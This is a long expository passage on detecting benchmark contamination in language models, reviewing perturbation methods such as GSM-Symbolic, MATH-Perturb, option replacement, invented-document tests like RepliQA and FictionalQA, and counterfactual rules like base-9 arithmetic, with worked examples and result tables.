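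The ICLR Blogposts analysis also found a fault in the one template that the original paper printed in full. The GSM8K question has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the balls from 85 to 200. The template therefore could never have produced the original question, and its sums are harder. Using a separate addition test, the analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is not far from the model's whole drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points.

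Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) then reran 20 of the open-weight models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so 50 versions of one question don't count as 50 independent results. Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant difference between the originals and the variants.

To test whether larger numbers explained the difference between the original questions and the variants, Długosz and colleagues calculated a load for each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits. The pencil question has a load of 2.08 with 4, 6 and 5, and 5.08 with 40, 60 and 50. They confirmed that numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than in the original questions, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges close. Once Długosz and colleagues adjusted for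 load, the difference remained significant for only four of the eight models.

Długosz and colleagues also rewrote the worked examples in the prompt, in two versions with ordinary sentences and two with Python code. For five of the eight models, the difference disappeared with all four prompts. For Phi-2, it disappeared only when the model wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that the model struggled with the calculations. By ruling out the other explanations they had tested, they concluded that only Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. All 20 models were older and had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so neither analysis shows how the larger models of 2025 and 2026 respond to new numbers.

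### A clause that changes nothing

Mirzadeh and colleagues built another test, GSM-NoOp, by adding a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

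This tests stored templates more than stored answers. If the only change to the pencil question were the added clause "two of the pencils are shorter than the rest", the answer would still be 19. A model that recalled 19 would therefore be right, but one that applies an operation to every number would be wrong.

Accuracy fell by up to 65%, with the largest drop in Phi-3-mini, and even o1-preview declined markedly. The ICLR Blogposts analysis confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse than on the original questions. Some models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, but a few that were weaker on ordinary GSM8K questions improved a great deal.

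The decline on GSM-NoOp is therefore much better established than the one on GSM-Symbolic, but its cause is less clear. School problems rarely include unnecessary numbers, so a solver has some reason to assume that each one matters. The ICLR Blogposts analysis suggests telling the models that some information may be irrelevant, which would help to show whether they are making this assumption or are unable to judge relevance. Długosz and colleagues did not rerun GSM-NoOp, so its results describe models from 2024.

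### Edits that keep the method and edits that break it

An evaluator can also test for a stored method by making a small change that requires a different one. If Mira "gives away 5 from each" instead of "gives away 5", she has 4 × (6 − 5) = 4 pencils left, and *ab* − *c* no longer works. Changing the numbers at the same time makes the errors more informative. With 3 boxes of 7 and 4 given away from each, the right answer is 9. A model that recalls the original answer will output 19, and one that applies the old method to the new numbers will output 17.

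*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of edit on 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition questions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two versions of each problem, changing as little text as possible. The simple edit kept the original solution method, the hard edit made that method unusable, and both changed the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the 18 models tested.

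| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The simple edits barely affected the two strongest models, which suggests that their scores on the original problems depended little on memorised answers, but MetaMath-13B lost nearly two thirds of its score. Huang and colleagues took problems from both the MATH training set, which developers may use freely, and the test set, which they should not use. MetaMath's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Llama 3.1 8B shows a weaker form of the same pattern, falling from 45.1% to 35.4% on training problems and rising slightly from 24.4%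 to 26.1% on test problems. The students edited both groups in the same way, so harder arithmetic is unlikely to explain a drop in only one of them. This comparison is therefore better evidence of memorisation than the average drop.

Every model did much worse on the hard edits, but Huang and colleagues note that these problems are also harder than the originals. Some edits raise the degree of a polynomial, for example, or make a number too large for trial and error. o1-mini's 16-point drop therefore reflects the extra difficulty as well as any reliance on old methods.

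To separate the two, Huang and colleagues read the errors models made on hard edits after solving an easier version of the same problem. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three speak in a set order and consecutive speakers must sit next to each other, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original condition and answered 1/12. It solved the problem in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attributed 30% of its mistakes to this confusion.

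Memorisation caused an estimated 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Each estimate comes from only 20 errors, so the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Word-for-word recitation was rare. For all but three models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard edits matched the original problem's answer, and a manual check found only one pair of identical responses. More often, a model carried over an assumption from the original problem that no longer held.

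Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, as a controlled substitute for memorisation. Nearly all the models improved on the simple edits. On the hard edits, the example helped with some problems but misled the models on others they had solved without it, so most gained less than 5% overall.

### Memorising and reasoning at the same time

Logic puzzles can be restructured without becoming much harder. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ava says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knaves". Ben must be a knave, because a knight would not call himself one. His statement is therefore false, so Ava is a knight. If Ben instead says "Exactly one of us is a knight", Ava is the knave and Ben is the knight.

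Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, wrote a program that generates such puzzles for two to eight characters, solves them, and replaces one statement or part of one so that the solution changes. They used it to define a memorisation score. Let Acc be the share of puzzles a model solves, and CR the share of those that it still solves after the change. Then

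LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those 90 after the change, CR is 40/90 and the score is 0.90 × 50/90 = 0.50, which is the share of all puzzles that the model solved only in their original form. The formula includes accuracy because a model that solves no puzzles cannot show inconsistency.

Ordinary inconsistency raises this score, just as it affects the consistent accuracy that Li and colleagues used. A model that has never seen the puzzles and solves any version with 90% probability would still score about 0.09. Xie and colleagues therefore compared puzzles from the training set with new ones. They trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, and the scores were generally higher on the training puzzles, reaching about 0.5 for those with eight characters. Changing the logic also produced higher scores than changing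 the wording, which suggests that the models could recognise a memorised puzzle when it was reworded.

However, the models were also learning to reason. After training on puzzles with one number of characters, they usually did better on puzzles with a different number, even when the training data contained only questions and final answers. Of the puzzles Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the share it could still solve after the change grew during training, while its memorisation score rose.

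Invented figures show how both can happen. Early in training, a model solves 20% of the puzzles and fails 80% of those after the change, so its memorisation score is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Later it solves all of them and fails 50% after the change, so its score is 0.50. It has memorised more puzzles, but it also solves 50% both before and after the change, up from 4%. A high memorisation score on a benchmark therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned nothing from it. This fits the gains on unseen puzzles that Spiesberger and colleagues found when they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates.

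### Replacing the correct option

Most multiple-choice questions have no numbers to change. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) propose a method that works for any subject, which is to replace the correct option with "None of the other answers". If the pencil question offers 14, 19, 24 and 29, the new options are 14, "None of the other answers", 24 and 29. A model that has linked the question with "19" can no longer choose it. It has to reject the other three options and choose one that has no connection with pencils or the original answer.

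They applied this to 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 unpublished questions from Spanish university entrance exams. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished exams, and individual losses ranged from 10% to 93%. These losses are relative to each model's original score. The average MMLU score fell by 36 percentage points, from about 66% to about 30%. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six models, with each test in its original language.

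| Model | MMLU | MMLU, correct option replaced | Private exams | Private exams, correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 93 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 77 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 84 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 89 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 30 | 77 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 68 | 10 |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that models depend on recall. But models lost nearly as much on the private exams, which they are unlikely to have seen, as on MMLU. If the two tests are otherwise comparable, exposure to the published questions accounts for only about 7 of the 57 percentage points of relative loss on MMLU, and the other 50 must have another cause.

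One likely cause is that the new format is harder. As in Li and colleagues' test, which made models judge each option separately, picking the best option is no longer enough, and a half-true option can mislead the model. Faulty questions also lower scores more, because a model that chooses a defensible option from the supposedly wrong ones is marked wrong, even though the original question may have offered a better answer.

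Models also seem to avoid the new option, "none of the others". Guessing among four options gives 25%, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the altered MMLU questions and a small model, Leniachat-Gemma-2B, scored 3%. A model that had only lost access to a memorised answer would do no worse than guessing. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from real exams that this option is seldom correct. Such a habit would also come from training, but it would not depend on contamination by these particular questions.

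Their other evidence for contamination is mixed. They report larger losses for questions in the original language than for translations, which models are less likely to have seen. But their average losses are slightly smaller in the original language. On MMLU the loss was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and on the private exams it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

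The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, were among the least affected. This could mean they rely less on recall, but they also write out their reasoning before answering, which helps with checking options one by one. Sánchez Salido and colleagues did not ask the other models to reason step by step, and note that doing so might change the results. They also had no human scores for comparison.

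To measure how much of the loss comes from the format, an evaluator could add "None of the other answers" to every question but make it correct in only a quarter of them. The questions where it is wrong would show whether its presence alone lowers a model's accuracy, and how often the model chooses it overall would show any bias for or against it. Running the same test on a model that has not seen the questions would show how much harder it is to reject three options than to pick one.

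### Noise in tables and measurements

Some tests give a model a table of data, such as patients' measurements, and ask it to predict the last column, such as whether each patient developed a disease. If the table is public, the model may recall a patient's row instead of predicting from the measurements. Evaluators can add noise to the measurements, but they usually have to leave the last column unchanged, because nobody knows what would have happened to a slightly different patient. Unlike in the example of the 19 pencils, the memorised answer is then still correct, so the noise helps only if it stops the model from recognising the row.

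A little noise is not enough to keep a row from being traced to its original. Suppose a patient is 52 years old, 171 cm tall and weighs 64.3 kg, with a blood glucose of 148. Changing the weight to 64.9 and the glucose to 147 prevents an exact match, but the new row may still be closer to the original than to any other in the table. More columns make the patient easier to identify. Edited questions are just as easy to trace. When Huang and colleagues used a standard text-similarity search to match their edited problems to the 279 originals, it almost always ranked the right one first. This didn't matter in their case, because the old answers were wrong for the edited problems.

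Too much noise, on the other hand, destroys the relation that the model is supposed to use. For a linear relation and independent random noise, the loss is easy to calculate. If the noise has a standard deviation *k* times that of the measurement itself, the correlation with the outcome shrinks by the factor

1 / √(1 + *k*²)

The correlation keeps 99% of its strength with *k* = 0.15, 71% with *k* = 1 and 45% with *k* = 2.

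The same percentage change can therefore be harmless in one column and very damaging in another. Incomes vary widely, so a change of 15% may leave most of the differences between people intact. For a body temperature of around 37 °C, a 15% change is about 5.5 degrees. If the temperatures in the table have a standard deviation of half a degree, *k* is 11 and only 9% of the correlation remains.

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, used noise of about this size. They cite Bordt and colleagues (2024) for the observation that language models memorise numerical data. They asked each of four models to write tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that it judged it could solve. They then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French, varied every number in the data by about 15%, and reordered lists. They gave each altered task back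 to the model that had written the original and asked it to solve the task or declare it infeasible.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each declared 79% of the altered tasks infeasible, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had been confident only because they had memorised the originals. But the researchers measured whether a model would attempt a task, not whether it answered correctly, and they made all the changes together, so the effect of changing the numbers alone is unknown.

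Some of the refusals may even have been correct. Raising a blood pH of 7.4 by 15% gives 8.5, which no living patient has. If the sides of a 3-4-5 triangle change independently, it is no longer right-angled, and a question that depends on the right angle has no valid answer. Kale and Nadadur checked 10% of the tasks by hand while developing the method, which may not have caught every such case. It is safer to change only the values that can vary freely, keep them within realistic limits, and recalculate everything that depends on them, as templates do.

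Evaluators have to find the right amount of noise for each table. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) mentions a mathematics benchmark that alters numbers at six levels, and evaluators could do the same with tables. At each level, they could fit an ordinary statistical model to the noisy data to see whether the measurements still predict the outcome. They could also give the language model the first few values of a noisy row and ask it for the original values of the rest. A level is usable if the statistical model still predicts well and the language model can no longer complete the row. A small table with many distinctive columns may have no usable level.

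## Invented entities, events and rules

Adding noise to a table of real patients may leave each row traceable to its original. An evaluator can avoid this by inventing the material, because no training text describes something that never happened.

Evaluators can invent facts or rules, and the two test different abilities. If the facts are fictional but ordinary rules hold, the model has to find the answer in a text supplied with the question. If the evaluator changes a rule, such as the number base, the model has to apply the new rule, and the procedure most common in its training gives a wrong answer.

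Invented facts suit questions that ask for a fact, but would add nothing to the pencil question, which doesn't depend on any outside fact. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" could become a question about the capital of an imaginary country, with a page of text that names it. The new question would test reading, not geography, so it couldn't replace a test of knowledge.

### RepliQA

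In *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) built a reading test from 17,954 invented documents, with five questions on each (89,770 in all). They hired a data company with 80 to 90 writers in India, who produced texts of about 1,000 words on 17 topics, including local news, company policies and regional folklore. The writers used random name generators to avoid naming real people and places. One document is about a ransomware attack on Greenfield University on 15 October 2023, and one of its questions is which incident on that date showed the part insiders play in security breaches.

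Other workers wrote the questions from an automatic summary, without seeing the document, so that some questions would have no answer in the text. About 20% have none, and the correct reply to those is "unanswerable". Separate annotators wrote the answers and marked the paragraph that supported each one.

Monteiro and colleagues tested 18 models on one fifth of the documents, and also tested six of those models without any document. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting pages about real things. The table shows recall, the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer.

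| Model | RepliQA, with document | RepliQA, without | TriviaQA, with document | TriviaQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 8.6 | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Mistral Large | 72.3 | 26.5 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| Mistral Small | 64.4 | 23.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.0 | 34.7 | 81.0 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.4 | 16.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8 | 19.4 | 71.0 | 61.0 |

Most of the models could answer the trivia questions about as well without the supporting page, and GPT-4o did better. On RepliQA, all six lost a large part of their score. (The RepliQA scores without a document cover only answerable questions. The paper does not specify this for the scores with a document, so the size of the loss is approximate.)

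Without a document, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a recall of 34.7%, but only 0.02% of its replies matched the reference answer exactly, and the highest exact-match figure for any of the six models was GPT-4o's 0.68%. Long replies score higher on recall because they contain some of the right words by chance, so the 34.7% doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 Turbo knew a third of the answers.

A few answers were still guessable. One question asks what a banshee is an omen of, and the answer is death, as in real folklore. Another asks what a Dr. Moreno noted about lack of sleep and mental health. Dr. Moreno is fictional, but poor sleep does harm mental health, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a mostly correct answer from general knowledge. The fact that a question asks for therefore has to be invented, as well as the names.

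Language models may also have helped write some of the documents, as Monteiro and colleagues accept. The company told its workers not to use them, but one text ends with "Content Removed as per User Request" and another with "Skipped as per the requirements", which look like remnants of a chatbot's reply. Such help could matter because a language model may find another model's inventions easier to guess than a person's.

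Monteiro and colleagues also compared the two tests with documents supplied. All the models they ran on both did better on TriviaQA, which they took as a hint that models rely more on memory than on reading. This evidence is weaker because RepliQA's reference answers can be whole sentences, while a trivia answer is usually a name, so a good reader may still score lower on RepliQA. A fairer comparison would pair articles about real and invented events, matched in length and style, and ask the same kinds of question about each.

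### FictionalQA

Paying people to write thousands of documents is slow and expensive. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, had a language model do the writing. Their aim was to study how models learn facts, which is easier when no model can have known the facts beforehand. (Researchers use fictitious authors to test unlearning for the same reason.) GPT-4o carried out each step:

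1. It wrote 100 short "seed" events, each from a given year and a few random words. The prompt ruled out time travel, space travel and quantum entanglement, to keep the events from turning into science fiction.
2. It expanded each event into a fact sheet of people, places, dates and reasons.
3. It turned each fact sheet into 15 documents in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts, which gave 1,500 documents.
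4. It wrote five questions about each document, or 7,500 in all.
5. It tried to answer every question twice, once "blind" and once with the document.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues removed exact duplicates and the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly when blind. This left 3,036 questions, about 40% of the total.

The blind check is a useful filter, but passing it once does not make a question unguessable. A stronger model might guess more, and so might the same model on a second attempt. If some guessable questions remain, an evaluator can correct for them in the same way as for memorised answers. If *b* is the score without the document and *s* the score with it, and the model gets the guessable questions right both times, the share of the others that it answers by reading is

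*r* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

A model that scores 0.70 with the document and 0.10 without it answers about 0.67 of the unguessable questions.

The training experiments showed that a model can improve almost as much on events it has not read about as on those it has, a problem that the blind check cannot detect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 95% ordinary web text and 5% fiction. In one experiment, the fiction covered two thirds of the events, and they then tested the models on all of the events, using four-option questions that the models had not seen in training. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 31.9% to 45.3% on the events it had read about and from 30.5% to 43.4% on the others.

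The wrong options, which a small model had picked from the answers to other questions, may explain part of the gain. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, including one that asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon. A model can rule it out there just by learning that discoverers have personal names. But this does not explain most of the gain. Even excluding the cases in which the model merely stopped choosing "Western and Eastern", it corrected 21% of its initial wrong answers about the events it had read about and 19% of those about the other events. Shared words and names did not explain the improvement either.

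Kirchenbauer and colleagues concluded that the model had mainly learned general patterns in the fiction, and that the stories may overlap more than they had intended. So if an evaluator replaces a leaked set of stories with new ones from the same generator, models trained on the old set may still have an advantage. The researchers have since released another version of the questions, in which GPT-5 mini wrote wrong answer options to fit each question.

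The realism of the documents also affects how well a model learns from them. Models trained on the fact sheets alone soon fitted them almost perfectly, but improved least on the questions. They improved more after training on the news stories, blog posts and other documents, which present each fact in several ways. Because there were far fewer fact sheets, the models were also trained on each one more times, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

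### Counting in base 9

Changing a task's rules tests whether a model relies on a procedure practised under the usual rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, introduced this approach on a broad scale, with 11 tasks that each had an ordinary version and at least one "counterfactual" version. They describe a task as a function *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the problem and *w* is the conditions under which a solver works on it. Addition in base 10 and addition in base 9 share *f* but differ in *w*. If both versions are equally hard, a model with a general method should do equally well on them.

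In base 9, a digit is worth nine times as much as it would be one place to the right. Mira's 4 boxes of 6 contain twenty-four pencils, which is two nines and six, written 26. After she gives away 5, she has nineteen left, which is two nines and one, written 21. The familiar answer "19" cannot be right, because base 9 has no digit 9. An answer of 18 would suggest that the model multiplied in base 10, wrote 24, and then subtracted in base 9.

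The pencil question is an imperfect test, however, because its numbers all have one digit and mean the same in both bases. A model could recall nineteen and convert it. Wu and colleagues used two-digit additions, where this does not work because the same numerals stand for different quantities in each base. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 and 63 in base 9.

The other tasks also changed familiar conditions. Models had to run programs in an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, find guitar chords after a change of tuning, and draw objects upside down.

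A model may fail such a task because it has not understood the new condition. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a simpler question whose answer also depends on the condition. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given number. The number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, all from early 2023. The models consistently did worse on the counterfactual versions, even when they passed the comprehension check, but still did better than chance on most tasks. In arithmetic, some fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Models that were stronger on the ordinary versions were usually stronger on the counterfactual ones too, so the researchers treated reasoning and recitation as matters of degree.

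The results across number bases support their view that practice matters. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed its gap, but a substantial gap remained for bases 9, 11 and 16.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the paired versions may not be equally hard. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. To find a note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key, a model may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Some "counterfactual" conditions may also be easier than intended, because the web contains upside-down drawings and base-9 sums that a model may have been trained on.

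### MatheMagic

A fixed set of changed rules can leak like any other test. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) instead provides a generator that takes calculation steps from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, applies one of nine rules, and works out the new answer. A random seed determines the sums and details such as which digits to swap, so evaluators can produce a new test whenever they need one or recreate an old one exactly. The table applies six of the rules to 24 − 5, the last step of the pencil question.

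| Rule | Working | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to the result | 19 + 5 | 24 |
| Negate the result | −(19) | −19 |
| Take the remainder after dividing by 11 | 19 − 11 | 8 |
| Write the result in base 8 | 2 × 8 + 3 | 23 |
| Reverse the digits of every number and of the result | 42 − 5 = 37 | 73 |
| Rotate the digits of every number and of the result by two places | 24 − 5 = 19 | 19 |

The last rule changes nothing here, because rotating a two-digit number by two places restores it. Such coincidences make the standard answer correct in about 20% of the tests, so a model that ignores the rules still gets those right. The generator could exclude these cases, as a well-constrained template does.

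Another weakness is that the first four rules in the table change only the result. A model can recall that 24 − 5 is 19 and then add 5 or change the sign, so it can still rely largely on a memorised answer. Reversing the digits prevents this by changing the calculation itself.

O'Brien and colleagues either had the models infer the rule from solved examples alone or gave them the rule, with or without examples. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over five tests of 405 questions.

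| Model | No rule, no examples | No rule, 8 examples | No rule, 512 examples | Rule, no examples | Rule, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 47.2 | 71.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 38.7 | 63.5 | 72.2 |

The scores in the first column do not measure reasoning, because a model given neither the rule nor examples cannot know what has changed. For every model except GPT-5, one sentence stating the rule helped more than 512 examples did. A low score with examples alone therefore often reflects difficulty in finding the rule, and the same model may be able to apply the rule once it is stated.

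GPT-5 scored 96.4% when given both the rule and the examples, which indicates that a strong model of 2025 could override ordinary arithmetic almost completely. It scored lower with the rule alone, perhaps partly because the wording was unclear. A hint that "the digits 2 and 8 were exchanged" leaves open whether to exchange them in the result as well. The generator often adds a clarifying note, but a sample prompt in the paper has the same ambiguity. That prompt swaps 1 and 7 and gives 10 × 3 = 210, which is 70 × 3 with the result left unswapped. Under the paper's definition of the rule, the result should also be swapped, giving 270.

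### Altered laws of physics

The same idea works for science. A model that has memorised the law of gravity can write it down without using any data, so an evaluator who wants to test whether it can discover a law from data has to change the law. For example, gravity could weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square.

Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, made 324 such tasks in 12 areas of physics. They modified known laws while keeping the units on both sides of the equation consistent, according to the review in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). The model chooses experiments, receives the measurements, and has to recover the hidden equation. Each area has three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law, and three levels of complexity for the surrounding system.

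*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses the benchmark with recent Gemini models and scores both the form of the equation and its predictions on 5,000 new inputs. A wrong equation can predict well over a limited range, so the prediction score cannot replace the score for form.

According to a summary of *NewtonBench* on the website Paper Notes, GPT-5 did best, finding the correct equation in 75.9% of cases overall but only 40.3% in the most complex systems. The laws are altered at every level of complexity, so this drop probably reflects the difficulty of the experiments more than a tendency to recall the familiar law.

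*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that interactive benchmarks of this type usually keep a known law, change its parameters, and tell the model which variables matter. A model can then start from the textbook equation and adjust it. *DiscoverPhysics* instead uses worlds with a range of non-standard forces, where the model places test particles and observes their paths.

An altered law is not always new, either. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a world in which force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push gives a steady speed. The model has to find the rule from 12 plain observations without using words such as "velocity", "mass" or "friction". But this rule is close to Aristotle's physics, which many books and web pages explain, so a model could recognise it instead of inferring it. The ban on words creates a separate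 problem, because a model breaks it by writing that friction plays no part, even if it has found the rule.

### Habit or inability

The main objection to changed rules is that a model may be able to reason under them and still fail because it reverts to the familiar ones. People have the same trouble, which psychologists call interference. A fast typist whose keyboard has two keys swapped will make many mistakes without having forgotten how to spell.

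Wu and colleagues suggested that people may also do worse under unfamiliar conditions when time is short, but can adapt if they have enough time to think and revise. On this view, people have the competence even when their performance falls short. Wu and colleagues did not test this on their own tasks. They counted worked examples as a kind of extra time for the model, and the gap remained, but examples don't give the model a chance to check its work. The models they tested also predate today's reasoning models, which can write long drafts before answering.

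O'Brien and colleagues examined errors for signs of interference from ordinary arithmetic. If the changed rule turns 19 into 73, an answer of 19 is a reversion to ordinary arithmetic, while 37 means that the model tried the new rule but left out the last step. As Qwen2.5 72B received more examples, it reverted less often but made more mistakes in applying the new rule, which eventually became the main source of error. For swapped and reversed digits, however, reversions remained common even after 512 examples.

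Several controls can help to separate interference from a lack of ability:

| Control | What it can rule out | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A comprehension check | The model misunderstood the condition | Passing an easy question doesn't guarantee that the model can apply the rule in a long one |
| A stated rule | The model could not find the rule | The wording may be ambiguous |
| A count of reversions | The errors come from a difficult procedure | A model that overlooks the rule also reverts |
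| An unaltered version of the task | The model can't do the task at all | The altered version may be harder |
| A human baseline | The changed rule is simply hard for everyone | People and models need comparable time and practice |

Recent physics benchmarks include some of these controls. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) has one scene with ordinary physics and 14 that each change one law. *SciGame* (2026) pairs original relations with altered ones and adds a "prior-only" condition, to compare what a model can do from background knowledge with what it can do from evidence. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) varies how much prior knowledge the model receives.

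Human baselines are rarer. O'Brien and colleagues did not set one, partly because of the cost and partly because it is hard to choose a fair time limit for someone reading hundreds of sums.

One of the MatheMagic rules makes "+" mean multiplication, so that 4 + 6 = 24. A more direct control would give the same definition to an unused symbol, so that 4 ◇ 6 = 24, which keeps the rule but removes the conflict with the usual meaning of "+". Suppose a model gets 95% of ordinary multiplications right, 90% with the new symbol, and 60% when "+" means multiplication. The unfamiliar definition then lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the usual meaning of "+" lowers it by another 30. The model can clearly multiply under a new rule, but does so unreliably when the rule conflicts with a symbol's usual meaning.

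Those 30 points count against the model if the test is meant to show how well it will follow users' unusual instructions. They are not evidence of contamination, because the habit comes from seeing many ordinary sums and would exist even if no test question had leaked. The 60% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of original questions the model can work out for itself.

### How long the protection lasts

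An invented fact is unknown only until someone publishes it and a developer trains on it. A model can then memorise that a ransomware attack hit Greenfield University just as it memorises that Canberra is the capital of Australia. One of the models that Sun and colleagues trained on RepliQA's questions learned nearly all the answers. The FictionalQA models improved after training on only the documents, so scores can rise even if the questions never leak.

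Monteiro and colleagues tried to delay this by dividing RepliQA into five parts. They released the first in June 2024 and the second that December, and scheduled the others at two-month intervals until 9 June 2025. They regard the first part as potentially leaked from late May 2024, before its release, because they had tested commercial models on it through outside services. An evaluator who runs a secret test on a company's servers has to trust the company not to keep it. With the schedule complete, RepliQA offers no assured protection against memorised answers from models whose training data extends past mid-2025.

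Generators last longer because they can produce new questions after the old ones leak. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 7B on thousands of MatheMagic examples. Its accuracy rose by up to 60.6 points on the training questions. On new questions, it rose much less for most rules and fell by 21.4 points for swapped digits, but it rose by 55.1 points for negation. A model can therefore learn at least the simplest rules from a published generator, and a larger model might learn more of them. Evaluators would then have to add new rules as well as new numbers. NewtonBench is more exposed because its 324 tasks use at most 108 altered laws (three difficulties and three versions in each of 12 areas), few enough for a model to memorise.

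Even after invented documents are published, an evaluator can check whether they have leaked into training data. In 2024, none of the six models tested without the documents matched more than 0.68% of RepliQA's answers exactly. If a newer model matches far more of them without the documents, it has probably trained on the test.

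## Moving a question to a new setting or new names

Domain transfer keeps the logical structure of the leaked question but replaces its names, vocabulary or subject matter. The model needs the same reasoning to answer it, but the text is no longer familiar. Inventing facts or changing rules, by contrast, produces a different question.

A question describes some things and the relations between them. A transfer *φ* maps each thing and relation to a counterpart in the variant. A relation *R* holds between *x* and *y* in the original exactly when its counterpart *R*′ holds between *φ*(*x*) and *φ*(*y*) in the variant. If the original answer is *a*, the variant's answer is *φ*(*a*).

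For the pencil question, the mapping could turn boxes into racks, pencils into test tubes, and giving away into breaking. The numbers stay the same, so the answer is still 19.

| What the evaluator replaces | The pencil question afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Omar buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5. How many are left? | 19 |
| Setting | A laboratory has 4 racks of 6 test tubes, and 5 tubes break. How many are intact? | 19 |
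| All familiar nouns | A zorb has 4 daxes of 6 feps and loses 5 feps. How many feps are left? | 19 |
| Setting and numbers | A laboratory has 7 racks of 8 test tubes, and 9 tubes break. How many are intact? | 47 |

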